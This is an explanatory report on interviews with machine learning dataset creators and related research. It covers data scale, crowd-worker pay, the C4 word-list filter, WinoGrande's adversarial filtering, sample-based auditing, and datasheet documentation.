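# How machine learning datasets get built: Will Orr and Kate Crawford's interviews with dataset creators

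## Who was interviewed, how, and what the two papers set out to do

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as sentences, photographs or film ratings, that researchers use to train or test a computer program called a model. The model learns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. During training, it makes predictions about the examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the predictions come close to the answers in the dataset. These answers are called the ground truth, which means they count as correct for training and testing.

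A training dataset supplies the examples from which a model learns. A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to measure and compare models, often on a public leaderboard. The makers' choices and mistakes affect both, but in different ways. If someone accidentally labels a plainly cheerful sentence "negative", the label pushes a model trained on it toward a wrong answer, while a model tested on it loses a point for reading the sentence correctly.

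Benchmarks also influence what the field works on. In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) point out that a popular benchmark marks certain problems as worth solving and sets the measure of success. A flaw in its construction can therefore mislead everyone who competes on it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a research review, lists biases in dataset creation and inadequate documentation among the known problems.

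Despite this influence, Will Orr and Kate Crawford found hardly any research that focused on dataset creators. In early 2022 they designed a study to fill that gap, as they explain in *Dataset Creators*, a Knowing Machines podcast episode about the work.

### The researchers and their project

Orr is a doctoral candidate at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School, with earlier degrees in sociology and applied data analytics. Crawford is a research professor at the same school and a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. She wrote *Atlas of AI* (2021), a book on the politics and material effects of AI. The study began as an internship project in 2022, when Orr joined the Microsoft Research group that works on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

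It continued at Knowing Machines, a research project led by Crawford on how people train machine learning systems to interpret the world. The team includes lawyers, artists and journalists as well as academics. The project also published a handbook by Ciston (2023), *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*. Microsoft Research and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the interview study.

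Crawford had argued for better dataset documentation for years before the interviews, and she co-authored the proposal for datasheets, structured documents that state how a dataset was made and what it is for. So she was not neutral on the subject, which is relevant to the recommendations about documentation.

### Choosing and interviewing the creators

Orr and Crawford use "dataset creator" to mean someone with substantial first-hand experience of designing, compiling and releasing a dataset. According to Knowing Machines, this person is usually listed as an author on the paper that announces the dataset. The term excludes the actors who perform in some video datasets and the crowd workers whom creators pay per small task through an online platform to write or label data.

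To find participants, Orr and Crawford began with the most cited datasets of recent years. They then approached creators through personal contacts and snowball sampling, in which participants lead researchers to other people. They also favored creators with a known interest in responsible practice. In *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) report that they contacted 47 people and interviewed 18, or 38%. When they built their datasets, 12 of the 18 worked at universities, 4 at non-profit organizations and 2 at companies. Some had led a whole project and others had contributed part of one, in both junior and senior roles. Most had worked on more than one dataset and drew on that experience in their answers.

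The interviews took place by teleconference between July and September 2022. They lasted 40 to 90 minutes and averaged about an hour. The questions covered each dataset from the first idea through collection, labeling and cleaning to release, and then how people had used it, who maintained it and when it went out of date.

Orr and Crawford analyzed the transcripts by thematic coding, which involves tagging passages that deal with the same matter and grouping the tags into broader themes. They coded iteratively, so that new themes could emerge while the interviews were still going on, and both of them checked the coding. Four themes ran through all the interviews. They also read the datasets' description files, licenses and publications to supplement the interviews.

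Participants could choose to appear by name, by dataset or anonymously, so the two papers give surnames for some of the people they quote, such as Nagel of Common Crawl, but not for the person who speaks about C4.

### Eighteen very different datasets

The table below groups the 18 datasets by what they contain.

| Kind of material | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Text from the web | Common Crawl (regular copies of web pages), C4 (a cleaned version of Common Crawl text) |
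| Images and video from the web | LAION-5B (links to images, with captions), YFCC100M (photos and videos from the site Flickr) |
| Language benchmarks | SQuAD 2.0, GLUE, SuperGLUE, WiC, WinoGrad, WinoGrande, TweetEval |
| Personal recommendation | MovieLens (film ratings), Amazon Reviews |
| Human emotion and action | IEMOCAP, UCF101, IKEA Assembly |
| Other images | Taskonomy (indoor scenes), WorldStrat (satellite images) |

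The datasets differed in content and in how they were collected. Some creators reused existing datasets, and some paid crowd workers or students to produce new material. Others relied on scraping, the automatic collection of web content, usually without asking the people who made it.

The datasets differ enormously in size. WinoGrad has 285 items, each a short language puzzle in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. UCF101 has 13,320 video clips of people doing things like playing the violin. Common Crawl releases 200 to 300 terabytes of text every month, and LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. One person could read all of WinoGrad in an afternoon, but looking at every image in LAION-5B for one second each would take about 185 years.

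A difficulty reported by the makers of both a 285-item puzzle set and a multi-billion-image collection probably does not come from the habits of one subfield. But a theme that fits all 18 cases has to be broad. "Limited resources", for example, can mean a missing grant in one project and a crashed file system in another.

### The two papers

Both papers appeared in 2024 and both draw on these 18 interviews, but they address different readers. *The social construction of datasets* came out in *New Media & Society*, a journal of communication research, and describes what creators struggle with. *Building Better Datasets* came out in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research*, where people who build datasets are more likely to see it, and gathers their advice. In brief, the papers set out:

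- four difficulties: the costs and benefits of scale, limited resources, reliance on shortcuts, and ambivalence about who is accountable for a dataset;
- seven recommendations, which include advice on data quality, diversity within datasets, learning from failures, and clear documentation of a dataset's limits and intended uses.

The interviews also covered privacy, copyright and the consent of data subjects, the people whose words, images or behavior a dataset records. In the podcast, Orr and Crawford call for teams that mix computer scientists with social scientists, and for more recognition of dataset work.

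Knowing Machines presents the recommendations as an answer to the difficulties. The difficulties distance creators from their datasets, and better practices might help creators care for them. But the same people described the problems and gave the advice, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. A creator who regrets skipping a check will recommend that others perform it. The interviews alone cannot show whether the advice works.

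### What "social construction" means here

Orr and Crawford use "social construction", a term from sociology in the first paper's title, to mean that human judgments and institutional limits shape what ends up in a dataset. They are arguing against the idea that a dataset, especially a very large one, is a neutral sample of the world.

In one of their examples, a team collects as many cat pictures as it can find online. Somebody still has to decide how many pictures are enough and how carefully to check the labels, though the team may seem to have made no choices because it never picked one cat over another. Other limits come from outside the team, such as a conference deadline, a small budget or a lawyer's instructions. The paper argues that such decisions remain in the finished dataset after everyone has forgotten them, and that models then learn from the dataset as if it simply showed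 the world as it is.

A constructed dataset can still contain real material, such as photographs of actual cats, and it can be accurate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist who worked on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about passages of text, told Orr that one strength of the work was that most of the answers it listed as correct were correct. People chose which passages and questions to include, but anyone can check the answers by reading the passages.

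Every dataset involves human choices, but showing that a particular choice made a model worse or harmed someone requires evidence about the dataset's contents and the model's behavior. Interviews can help researchers decide where to look for that evidence.

### What the interviews can show

Orr and Crawford draw on laboratory studies, a tradition in which sociologists and anthropologists observe scientists at work, often for months. They write that they analyze "datasets-in-the-making" instead of finished products. Their method fits this description only in part, because they asked people to recall how they had made datasets rather than watching them do it. In some cases the work was a decade or more old. UCF101 dates from 2012, and IEMOCAP, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, dates from 2008.

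People forget details over such periods, and even over shorter ones. When Orr spoke again with Chandra Bhagavatula, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who worked on WinoGrande, Bhagavatula guessed that it had taken about two months to get crowd workers to write questions in the right format, but added, "I don't exactly remember." The written record can fill only some of these gaps because, as Orr and Crawford observe, research articles seldom describe the messy parts of the work. The interviews were meant to recover those parts.

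The sociologist Isak Engdahl observed dataset creation more closely in *Pixels and Weights* (2025), following the making of one benchmark for 14 months, though mostly online. The benchmark consists of video from cameras that people in many countries wore during daily life. Engdahl interviewed 15 computer scientists and machine learning practitioners, watched recordings of the team's workshops, and read its forum, code pages and labeling instructions.

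The creators described the activities in the footage as unscripted. Engdahl found that they had started from a list of activities based on an American government survey of domestic life. One team member asked applicants about their routines and suggested which items on the list they might record. Others set time limits for particular activities so that no one would send in endless hours of the same thing. The footage still showed people mostly doing things they normally did, but it was less spontaneous than the description suggests, and the published article from this research, *Agreements ‘in the wild’*, questions whether the activities occurred naturally. A creator looking back after several years might well leave out the list and the time limits as routine administration.

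Interviews can reveal what inspecting a dataset cannot, such as why its makers stopped checking it or whom they think responsible for its misuse. Several participants also described decisions that reflect poorly on their own work. Such admissions deserve more trust than a creator's general assurance of having been careful, because people have little reason to make them up.

A sample of 18 people is also a reasonable size for identifying shared concerns. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a comparable study of how data scientists decide what a model should predict, reports that the same themes were recurring after 15 participants and describes this as a sign that further interviews would add little. Orr and Crawford could not estimate what proportion of all dataset creators has these concerns, and they acknowledge that their sample is "by no means representative."

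The makeup of the sample limits the study more than its size does. Two-thirds of the interviews were with creators in the United States, and the rest were with creators in the United Kingdom, elsewhere in Europe and Australia. The study therefore has no first-hand accounts of how teams in China, India or Africa build datasets. Orr and Crawford also preferred to interview people with a known interest in responsible practice, which probably skews the sample. If even these creators took shortcuts, less concerned ones may have taken more. The skew may also make the recommendations look more widely accepted than they are.

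Company staff were generally reluctant to talk, which Orr and Crawford attribute to commercial secrecy. The study's evidence about company practice comes from a handful of people, one of them a former Google employee. Orr and Crawford acknowledge this gap and leave the experience of creators at large technology companies to future research. The gap is serious because those companies train many of the most widely used models on data they do not describe publicly.

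Orr and Crawford did not interview the workers who label data either. Creators complained that some crowd workers misread instructions or submitted careless answers. Crowd workers might reply that the instructions were unclear or the pay too low, and the interviews provide no way to weigh one account against the other.

The interviews ended in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Orr and Crawford did not cover synthetic data (examples generated by a model), which has since become common in training datasets. The podcast fills a little of this gap, as Orr returns to Jia and Bhagavatula and the discussion covers crowd workers who use ChatGPT to produce answers they are paid to write themselves. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) is a better comparison because it draws on interviews with 30 dataset curators between November 2023 and March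 2024, a year or more after ChatGPT appeared, though it has a narrower subject, what prevents people from building fair datasets.

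## Choosing what to collect and how much: scale, money and labor

A dataset creator first has to decide whether to reuse data, scrape it or get people to produce it. Of the 18 datasets Orr and Crawford covered, seven reused existing data and five used scraped material. Four relied on crowd workers or actors, and one of these, SQuAD 2.0, combined crowd work with scraped text. Experts wrote the puzzles in WinoGrad, and users supplied the film ratings in MovieLens.

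Scraping yields the most items for the money, but the creator is limited to what people have put online. Crowd workers can write what a project needs, but each item costs money. Reusing existing resources can be harder than it looks. Jose Camacho-Collados worked on WiC, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. He had expected existing resources to make the job easier, but he recalled having to start again after a lot of work and finding it hard to recreate the earlier steps.

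### Starting from the largest possible collection

Many interviewees began by asking how much they could get. Julian McAuley, who collected Amazon Reviews, told Orr and Crawford that he wondered what "the biggest possible dataset" of its kind would be. A creator of the photo collection YFCC100M said machine learning people "wanted to have everything".

The dataset creators had technical reasons for wanting large datasets. Neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, learn poorly from a handful of examples. Robin Jia explained on the Knowing Machines podcast that these networks can learn to answer questions about a text quite well from 100,000 pairs of questions and answers. Jenia Jitsev of LAION-5B made the stronger claim that a larger dataset by itself forces a system to develop abilities for new tasks. Research on language models has also tied larger training datasets to better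 performance.

Dataset users also push for more data. They complained that even Common Crawl, one of the largest public text collections, was not big or complete enough. MovieLens users kept asking for more information about the people behind the ratings, putting their own demand for data ahead of those people's privacy.

### Does scale drown out bad data?

Interviewees often suggested that low-quality items have little effect in a large enough dataset, and some thought the same of socially harmful content. On the podcast, Orr disagreed, arguing that scale "exponentially increases" the noise. A calculation that is not from the interviews helps test both claims. If 1% of the 400 million image-caption pairs in LAION-5B's predecessor were bad, that dataset would contain 4 million bad pairs. At the same rate, LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs would include 58.5 million bad ones.

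If the share of bad pairs stays at 1%, the numbers of bad and good pairs both grow about 15-fold. That growth is proportional, not exponential. The share could rise, though, if a team uses up the cleanest sources first and then turns to worse ones.

The damage from that 1% depends on the kind of fault. Random mistakes do the least damage. If 1% of cat photographs carry a random wrong label, the right label outnumbers the wrong ones 99 to 1, and a larger dataset helps a model pick out the pattern.

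Collecting more data from a slanted source does not correct the slant. One curator quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* observed that web data associates nursing with women more often than with men. Collecting ten times as many pages from the same web would reproduce that association more precisely. Geographic coverage has a similar problem. Another curator found plenty of images from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa.

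Some items are also harmful on their own, such as a photograph that exposes someone's medical condition. Adding a billion harmless pictures does not reduce that harm, so the number that matters for this kind of content is the 58.5 million. The claim that scale beats noise is therefore reasonable for random errors but wrong for the content people worry about most. Scale also makes such content harder to find, since nobody can look through billions of items.

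### Money, machines, deadlines and small teams

All the participants mentioned pressure on time, money or computing. Crawling the web takes a lot of computing, and crowd workers cost money. Creators worked against conference deadlines, funding periods and company schedules, and some feared that a rival group was building a similar dataset. A creator of C4 described looking for the fastest way to satisfy the constraints.

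Some obstacles were mundane. The YFCC100M team crashed several file systems when it tried to download its own images. Large research computers usually work best with a few big files, but the team had millions of tiny ones.

Most teams were very small. OpenAI used 41 months of Common Crawl's data to help train GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, but at the time of the interviews Sebastian Nagel was the only person at Common Crawl with the technical ability to collect and prepare the dataset. He said he had to be "very lazy, just as an engineer", and chose tasks he could finish quickly, while problems that needed more time had to wait. He also worked on improving future crawls rather than cleaning old ones, although people still use the old ones.

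That account describes 2022. Three years later, Vaughan (2025) thanked several team members by name in *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*. For October 2026, Common Crawl reports 2.16 billion web pages and 371 tebibytes (about 408 terabytes) of uncompressed content. The October 2025 crawl was larger, at 2.61 billion pages, so the monthly collection does not always grow.

### Undervalued work and the people who do it

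Creators connected these shortages to the low standing of data work. Chandra Bhagavatula said the research community values work on models more than work on datasets, even though better data can let smaller models do well. Crawford added that dataset work often gets little money, time or computing. Some creators hardly saw data work as a profession. McAuley called it "just something people do", and a C4 creator did not identify as a "dataset person".

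These complaints are somewhat credible because they come mostly from people whose own data work got noticed. Participants also praised one improvement, the separate track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The curators in *A Taxonomy* made the same complaint a year or more later, and one described data as "a second-class citizen" in the field.

Much of the labor never appears in a research paper. WinoGrande's creators wanted crowd workers to write puzzles in the style of WinoGrad. Bhagavatula recalled that the team spent roughly two months on the question format alone, repeatedly testing and correcting it, and still had other problems to solve. They also had to build and maintain a group of reliable workers.

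Jia said that a team with a fixed budget has to decide what data it wants and then gets "one shot" at collecting it on a large scale. Hiring more workers gets the job done sooner, but some of them may do it less well.

*The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews about setting pay and judging work with 52 people who had hired workers through online platforms, mostly Amazon Mechanical Turk. Students conducted the interviews between November 2022 and January 2023. Eleven of the 52 set pay by multiplying their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, by the time they thought the task would take. Another 11 picked a sum that felt right, such as 50 cents.

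Even the minimum-wage method depends on a good estimate of how long a task takes. Only three creators ran a formal trial with workers to get one, and twelve made a rough guess. A creator who expects a task to take five minutes and wants to pay $12 an hour will offer $1. If the task takes ten minutes, the worker earns $6 an hour.

Dataset creators used various tests to screen workers and check their answers. One required workers to have had 95% of their past tasks approved, and another required 99%. Some recorded typing speed or looked for suspicious patterns in multiple-choice answers, and several relied on instinct. Some rejected any answer that disagreed with the majority, which also penalizes careful workers who notice something the others missed. Rothschild and colleagues found that people blamed workers for bad data but didn't ask who had produced the data when it was good.

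One requester calculated that paying considerably more for workers with Amazon's "Master" status saved money because their results were so much better. But another thought the label meant little, so this is weak evidence that higher pay generally saves money.

Companies that supply workers can make it harder to see what those workers are paid. A curator in *A Taxonomy* believed that a vendor had adjusted pay fairly for different countries but could not get the figures because they were confidential. None of this research includes the workers' own accounts, and it dates from 2022 to 2024, so it does not show what data workers earn now.

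### The IKEA Assembly dataset

The IKEA Assembly team planned for diversity in its dataset, achieved part of it and ran out of money for the rest. The dataset consists of videos of people putting together furniture. *The IKEA ASM Dataset* (Ben-Shabat, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes 371 assemblies by 48 people, filmed by three cameras. The participants built side tables, coffee tables, TV benches and drawers, some on the floor and some at a work surface.

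The team chose five settings, including offices, labs and family homes. Stephen Gould, one of the creators, explained that learning algorithms are "lazy" and pick up the simplest signal available. If people had built drawers only in the office, a model could have learned to recognize the office instead of the drawers. So the team had different people assemble different furniture in the same room, and also tested models on a family room and an office that did not appear in the training videos.

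Recruiting a varied group of people went less well. Most of the 48 participants were students from the team's computer science department, in their early 20s, and only a quarter were women. Gould wanted a better balance, but the team was short of time and money and did not want to throw out videos it already had. Reaching equal numbers without recruiting anyone else would have meant dropping 24 of the 36 men, half of all the participants.

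The team then tested standard pose estimators, programs that locate a person's joints in an image. One of them, OpenPose, missed the true position by an average of 15.3 pixels for men and 19.2 for women. Another, STAF, was off by 17.6 pixels for men and 24.1 for women. The gap between men and women worried the team because people might use the dataset well beyond furniture, for example with robotic arms in factories.

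The experiment does not support Orr and Crawford's view that this gap resulted from the unbalanced dataset. Other researchers had already trained these programs on other images, and the IKEA videos only exposed the weakness. The team's own guess fits better: the men and women dressed differently, some Iranian participants wore headscarves, and the earlier training images may have shown too little of such clothing.

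Further training on the IKEA videos, despite their shortage of women, nearly closed OpenPose's gap, bringing the average error to 13.8 pixels for men and 14.0 for women. But the retrained program found no joints in six frames of women, compared with one before, and the average leaves out such frames.

The size of the original gap also depends on the measure. When Ben-Shabat and colleagues counted how many joints each program placed within 10 pixels of the right spot, OpenPose scored about 47% for both sexes. This suggests it located most women's joints as well as men's but made larger errors for women when it failed. With only about a dozen women in the dataset, a few people in loose clothing could account for much of the difference. The imbalance therefore makes it harder for the team to tell how serious the problem is.

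### Who gains from free datasets

Many creators released their data to help people with fewer resources. Nagel wanted researchers, students and startups to have large amounts of web text without running their own crawler. Jitsev hoped to "democratize" the study of large models. But a free dataset is only useful to someone who can process it, and some creators needed a supercomputer to use their own. Orr and Crawford argue that the benefits go largely to companies that can afford the computing.

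Company researchers also use public data because their employers' own data can be hard to get. McAuley described the approval process as slow, bureaucratic and political, though some of the rules protect customers' privacy. He received many questions about Amazon Reviews from people at Amazon, who were probably using his copy of public reviews while they waited for permission to use internal data. Max Harper of MovieLens called industrial researchers "data-starved", and Alex Wang, who worked on GLUE, thought datasets were probably worth more to industry than to universities.

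Nobody knows how common this is, because companies leave little trace of it apart from citations in their papers. Students can still use a dataset that a company uses. The argument about computing applies mainly to giant collections like LAION-5B. An ordinary laptop can handle the smallest version of MovieLens, which has 100,000 ratings, and WorldStrat's creators made their satellite images usable on modest computers so that charities could work with them.

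### What creators advise, and who can afford it

Three of the seven recommendations concern these early choices. Creators should make their data diverse, start early and revise as they go, and build the datasets they need.

Diversity here covers rooms, lighting and objects as well as people. But adding people from a marginalized group does not always help that group. If the police already watch a group closely, adding photographs of its members may make that surveillance more accurate.

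The second recommendation seems to conflict with Jia's experience of having only one chance to collect data. Camacho-Collados said a first version has "almost zero chance" of being the final one, but a team that has spent its budget cannot collect everything again. Teams can avoid this problem by making their mistakes on small batches, where they cost less, as WinoGrande's creators did when they spent those weeks on the question format. Gould likewise advised improving the instructions for crowd workers as their answers come in.

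Harper complained that too many researchers rely on datasets they find online, and Wang wanted researchers to be more willing to work with human annotators. This can be difficult in practice, and Wang's own GLUE is one of the seven datasets in the study that consist of existing material.

Orr and Crawford advise researchers to make datasets suited to their needs instead of relying on scraped data or poor substitutes. This advice is hardest to follow for people with the least money. Orr and Crawford concede that the labor, computing and money required may put outsiders off, especially with images and video, but they repeat the advice without saying who will pay. Their call on the podcast for proper time and resources comes closer to an answer, but it is a request to institutions, and an individual creator cannot act on it.

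The curators in *A Taxonomy* ran into the same limits. One spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow scraping. Another had trouble finding medical experts to label X-rays and similar images, even at $75 or $100 an hour. A third pointed out that collecting pictures in remote regions might mean buying people smartphones first. The paper therefore puts institutional changes first, recommending that funders pay for maintaining datasets and that the field accept the local minimum wage as the lowest pay for data workers.

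For a team without such support, the realistic choice is often a small benchmark. WinoGrad's 285 puzzles needed expert time but no crawler or large workforce. A test of that size is fairly coarse. If a model scores 90%, chance alone could account for about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish a good model from a poor one but not two good models from each other. Some of the curators in *A Taxonomy* also chose small benchmarks. One doubted that anyone would train a model on a fair dataset unless it was very large, and turned to smaller datasets for evaluation.

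## Filtering, checking and documenting the data

After collecting data, a team removes what it does not want, checks the rest and documents the result for other people. Scraped data is usually filtered automatically, which Orr and Crawford count among the shortcuts that creators take. C4, the cleaned version of Common Crawl text, is the most useful example because other researchers later measured its filter's effects.

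### The word list behind C4

Nine Google engineers made C4 to train the language model T5. They started from Common Crawl's April 2019 copy of the web and used a program to remove placeholder text, very short pages and anything it did not classify as English. The program then deleted every page that contained any word from a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

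In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr traces this list of more than 400 words to engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock, who wrote it to clean up the suggestions in a search box. C4 uses the list to remove whole pages, so a word that shouldn't be on it removes more text there than in the search box, where it only removes one suggestion.

A C4 creator said the team took the list "as is" because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the dataset. Google would not have let them release their own list anyway. The same creator called the filter "boneheaded", but thought it would probably not hurt the model, since most benchmarks don't mention sex. The argument from neutrality is weak because a team that adopts someone else's list is still deciding what to delete, and understands that decision less well than if it had reviewed the words itself.

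In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. They grouped a random 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

One reason may be page length. Based on their totals, the removed pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, and the pages that stayed averaged about 430. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, so deleting pages for a single word removes a larger share of the long ones.

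Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates a text's dialect and found that the word list had also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. But pages in African American English were already scarce. They make up 0.07% of the finished C4, and working backward from the removal rate gives only about 0.11% before the word list was applied. Most of the shortage therefore came from the web crawl, the earlier filters or the dialect program, which was trained on tweets and may not recognize the dialect in more formal writing.

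Orr and Crawford write that the filter disproportionately removed health content for LGBTQI+ communities. Dodge and colleagues give no separate figure for health content, but they found that pages mentioning sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages mentioning race or ethnicity. They also read a random sample of 50 removed pages. Most of those mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

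Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web data. Dropping the list without replacing it would have returned roughly 9 million largely sexual pages to C4, so a team still needs another filtering method and needs to check what that method removes.

### WinoGrande's filter for easy questions

WinoGrande's creators filtered for a different reason, to remove questions that a model could answer from superficial patterns. In one of their examples, a monkey loves playing with the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A model can pick the balls by matching "loves" with "exciting", since both are positive words.

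Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, describe how the filter finds such questions:

1. A language model turns each question into a series of numbers.
2. The program trains 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, and has each one guess the answers to the rest.
3. Each question gets a score, the share of guesses that matched its listed answer.
4. The program deletes up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they score at least 75%, and starts again. It stops when fewer than 500 qualify.

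This left 12,282 of 43,972 questions. The best model at the time answered 79.1% of them correctly, compared with 94% for people.

One of WinoGrande's creators told Orr and Crawford that the filter also favored "noisy" examples. Under the scoring rule, a wrong answer key can make an easy question look hard. Suppose the key wrongly lists "blocks" for the monkey question and 18 of 20 classifiers guess "balls". The program counts those 18 guesses as mistakes, gives the question a score of 10% and keeps it as a hard one.

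The team had reduced this risk by having three other workers check every question and throwing out about a third of them. But the filter concentrates any remaining errors. If 1% of the 43,972 questions had wrong answers and all of those survived, they would make up 3.6% of the final set.

The filter also damaged the design of the puzzles. Workers wrote them in pairs of nearly identical sentences, where changing one word flips the answer, but the filter often deleted only one of the two. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions lack a partner. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the remaining sentences do not meet the original rules for such puzzles.

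### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to weaken the model's hacking ability. It did this before publishing the weights, the internal numbers that allow anyone to run and modify a model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training, so the filtering probably did not affect the original web text.

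Moonshot knew what it wanted to reduce and measured the result, which the C4 team did not do. But the effect was modest. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, even without the deleted material. You also can't tell from the test score whether the filter removed material that helps people defend their systems. Someone would have to examine what was deleted, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4.

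### Is a large dataset too big to audit?

A creator of C4 told Orr and Crawford that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit", especially by hand. Creators of large datasets rarely looked at what they had collected, and some felt they could not take responsibility for contents they had never seen.

They are right if auditing means viewing everything, since LAION-5B would take one person those 185 years. A random sample would take far less time, but it could miss many bad items. Orr and Crawford do not calculate how many. If someone viewed 1,000 random items and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad items could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In LAION-5B, that is about 17.5 million items.

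Larger samples lower the limit, as the table shows. It assumes that the viewer finds no bad items and would recognize one.

| Bad items that could remain | Random sample needed | Viewing time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 17,500 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 17.5 million | about 200 days without a break |

Even a team with a very large dataset should find out whether a fault is common, because checking a sample takes an afternoon. Sampling doesn't work for content that is rare and very harmful, where even 1,000 items matter. To find that content, a team needs a program that searches the whole collection.

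### The checks creators recommend

The first of the seven recommendations in *Building Better Datasets* is about quality, and its checks are fairly simple. Creators advise people to look at their data, slice it into parts to see how the items are distributed, and test whether values are what they should be.

Looking at the data can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Knowing Machines' essay collection *9 ways to see a Dataset* uses see:set, a tool the project built for examining training datasets. But imbalances are hard to spot by looking at one item after another, so a team has to count. Dodge and colleagues grouped pages in C4 by host country and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. A server's location is a rough guide to where a writer lives, but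 the gap is too large to ignore.

Automated tests for unexpected values catch broken items. For example, some of WorldStrat's satellite images had black bars across them. A person who opens one of these images sees the problem immediately, but someone checking only a sample might never open one. A program can check every image by measuring how much of it is completely black. Such a test only catches faults that someone has thought of, so it works best after a person has looked at a sample and noticed some bars.

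None of this is standard practice. In 2024 Qian and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on datasets at a single organization. According to *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), the interviewees all treated quality as a priority, but they had no shared definition of it and often just inspected the data ad hoc.

Since then, models have taken over some of the checking. An engineer in the car industry told Gopinath and colleagues that the team trains a model on its labeled data, runs it on all of that data and sends the items it gets badly wrong back for relabeling. WinoGrande's filter instead treats a wrong prediction as a sign of a good, difficult question. A wrong prediction can mean either, so a person has to read at least some of the items. A model trained on flawed labels can also miss the same flaws, so a team can have people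 check a random sample of what the model passed to estimate how much it misses.

### Publication, citations and scores as substitutes

Many creators relied on other people's approval instead of checking the data themselves. TweetEval combines existing datasets of tweets, and one of its creators said the team did not check most of them for bias because they were already published. Alex Wang of GLUE described benchmarks with many citations as "implicitly community vetted".

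A citation shows only that someone knows or uses a dataset. Zamir, who worked on UCF101 and Taskonomy, told Orr and Crawford that the system reinforces itself. Reviewers expect authors to test a new model on the same benchmarks as earlier models, so old benchmarks collect more citations, which make them look more trustworthy. For example, developers still frequently test new language models on WinoGrande six years after its release, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

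Zamir said that authors who admit limitations get rejected more often because reviewers copy those limitations into their reviews. Orr and Crawford conclude that peer review encourages creators to hide problems. If so, publication may be a less reliable sign of a dataset's quality. But Zamir was describing a general impression, and I know of no count of rejections that supports it.

In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), Winata, Anugraha and colleagues examined 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track between 2022 and 2024. They found that accepted and rejected papers included guidelines for their data work about equally often, which they take as a sign that even rejected authors follow the conference's policy. Acceptance is therefore a poor indicator of whether a dataset's makers had such guidelines.

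Accuracy scores are the third substitute. A high score can mean that a model has found a pattern like the one in the monkey question. Researchers may also pick the benchmark on which their model scores best, and Zamir said people prefer an easier problem because it is easier to publish. Sometimes the test material is already in the training data. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained exact copies of some GLUE test inputs, with the share ranging from under 2% to 53.6% across parts of the benchmark. Those copies came without answers, but C4 also contained about a quarter of the target summaries for one summarization test, and a model could have memorized them.

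### Datasheets and what they leave out

Orr and Crawford recommend that creators document their work in a datasheet. The idea comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which Timnit Gebru wrote with Crawford and five others. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, distribution and maintenance, along with legal and ethical questions. Creators should update it as the dataset changes.

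WorldStrat comes with code that lets other people rerun the steps that produced the dataset. Similar code would have spared Jose Camacho-Collados from having to reconstruct his own earlier work on WiC. C4 also came with code, but running it cost thousands of dollars, so few people could check the result until Dodge and colleagues offered a copy to download.

C4 also shows the limits of describing how a dataset was processed. The team had disclosed the word list, and a datasheet would have recorded it under processing, but readers still would not have known that the list removed 42% of the pages in one dialect. Dodge and colleagues therefore want creators of web datasets to document what they excluded as well as what they kept.

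Winata and colleagues make the broader complaint that datasheets contain open questions with no standard for a good answer, and that conference checklists often accept a "yes" or "no". An author can therefore fill in every field and reveal little about quality. Winata and colleagues instead propose DataRubrics, a rubric that people or a language model can use to score a dataset paper on ten points, including its sources, annotators, quality checks and code.

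The DataRubrics trial suggests caution about both human and automatic scores. A recheck of 100 human judgments, done with a model's help, found that 26% were wrong even though a second expert had reviewed them. Many of the errors confused human labels with model-generated ones, and the automatic scores contained similar mistakes. A more basic limit is that DataRubrics grades the paper describing a dataset, which may not match the data.

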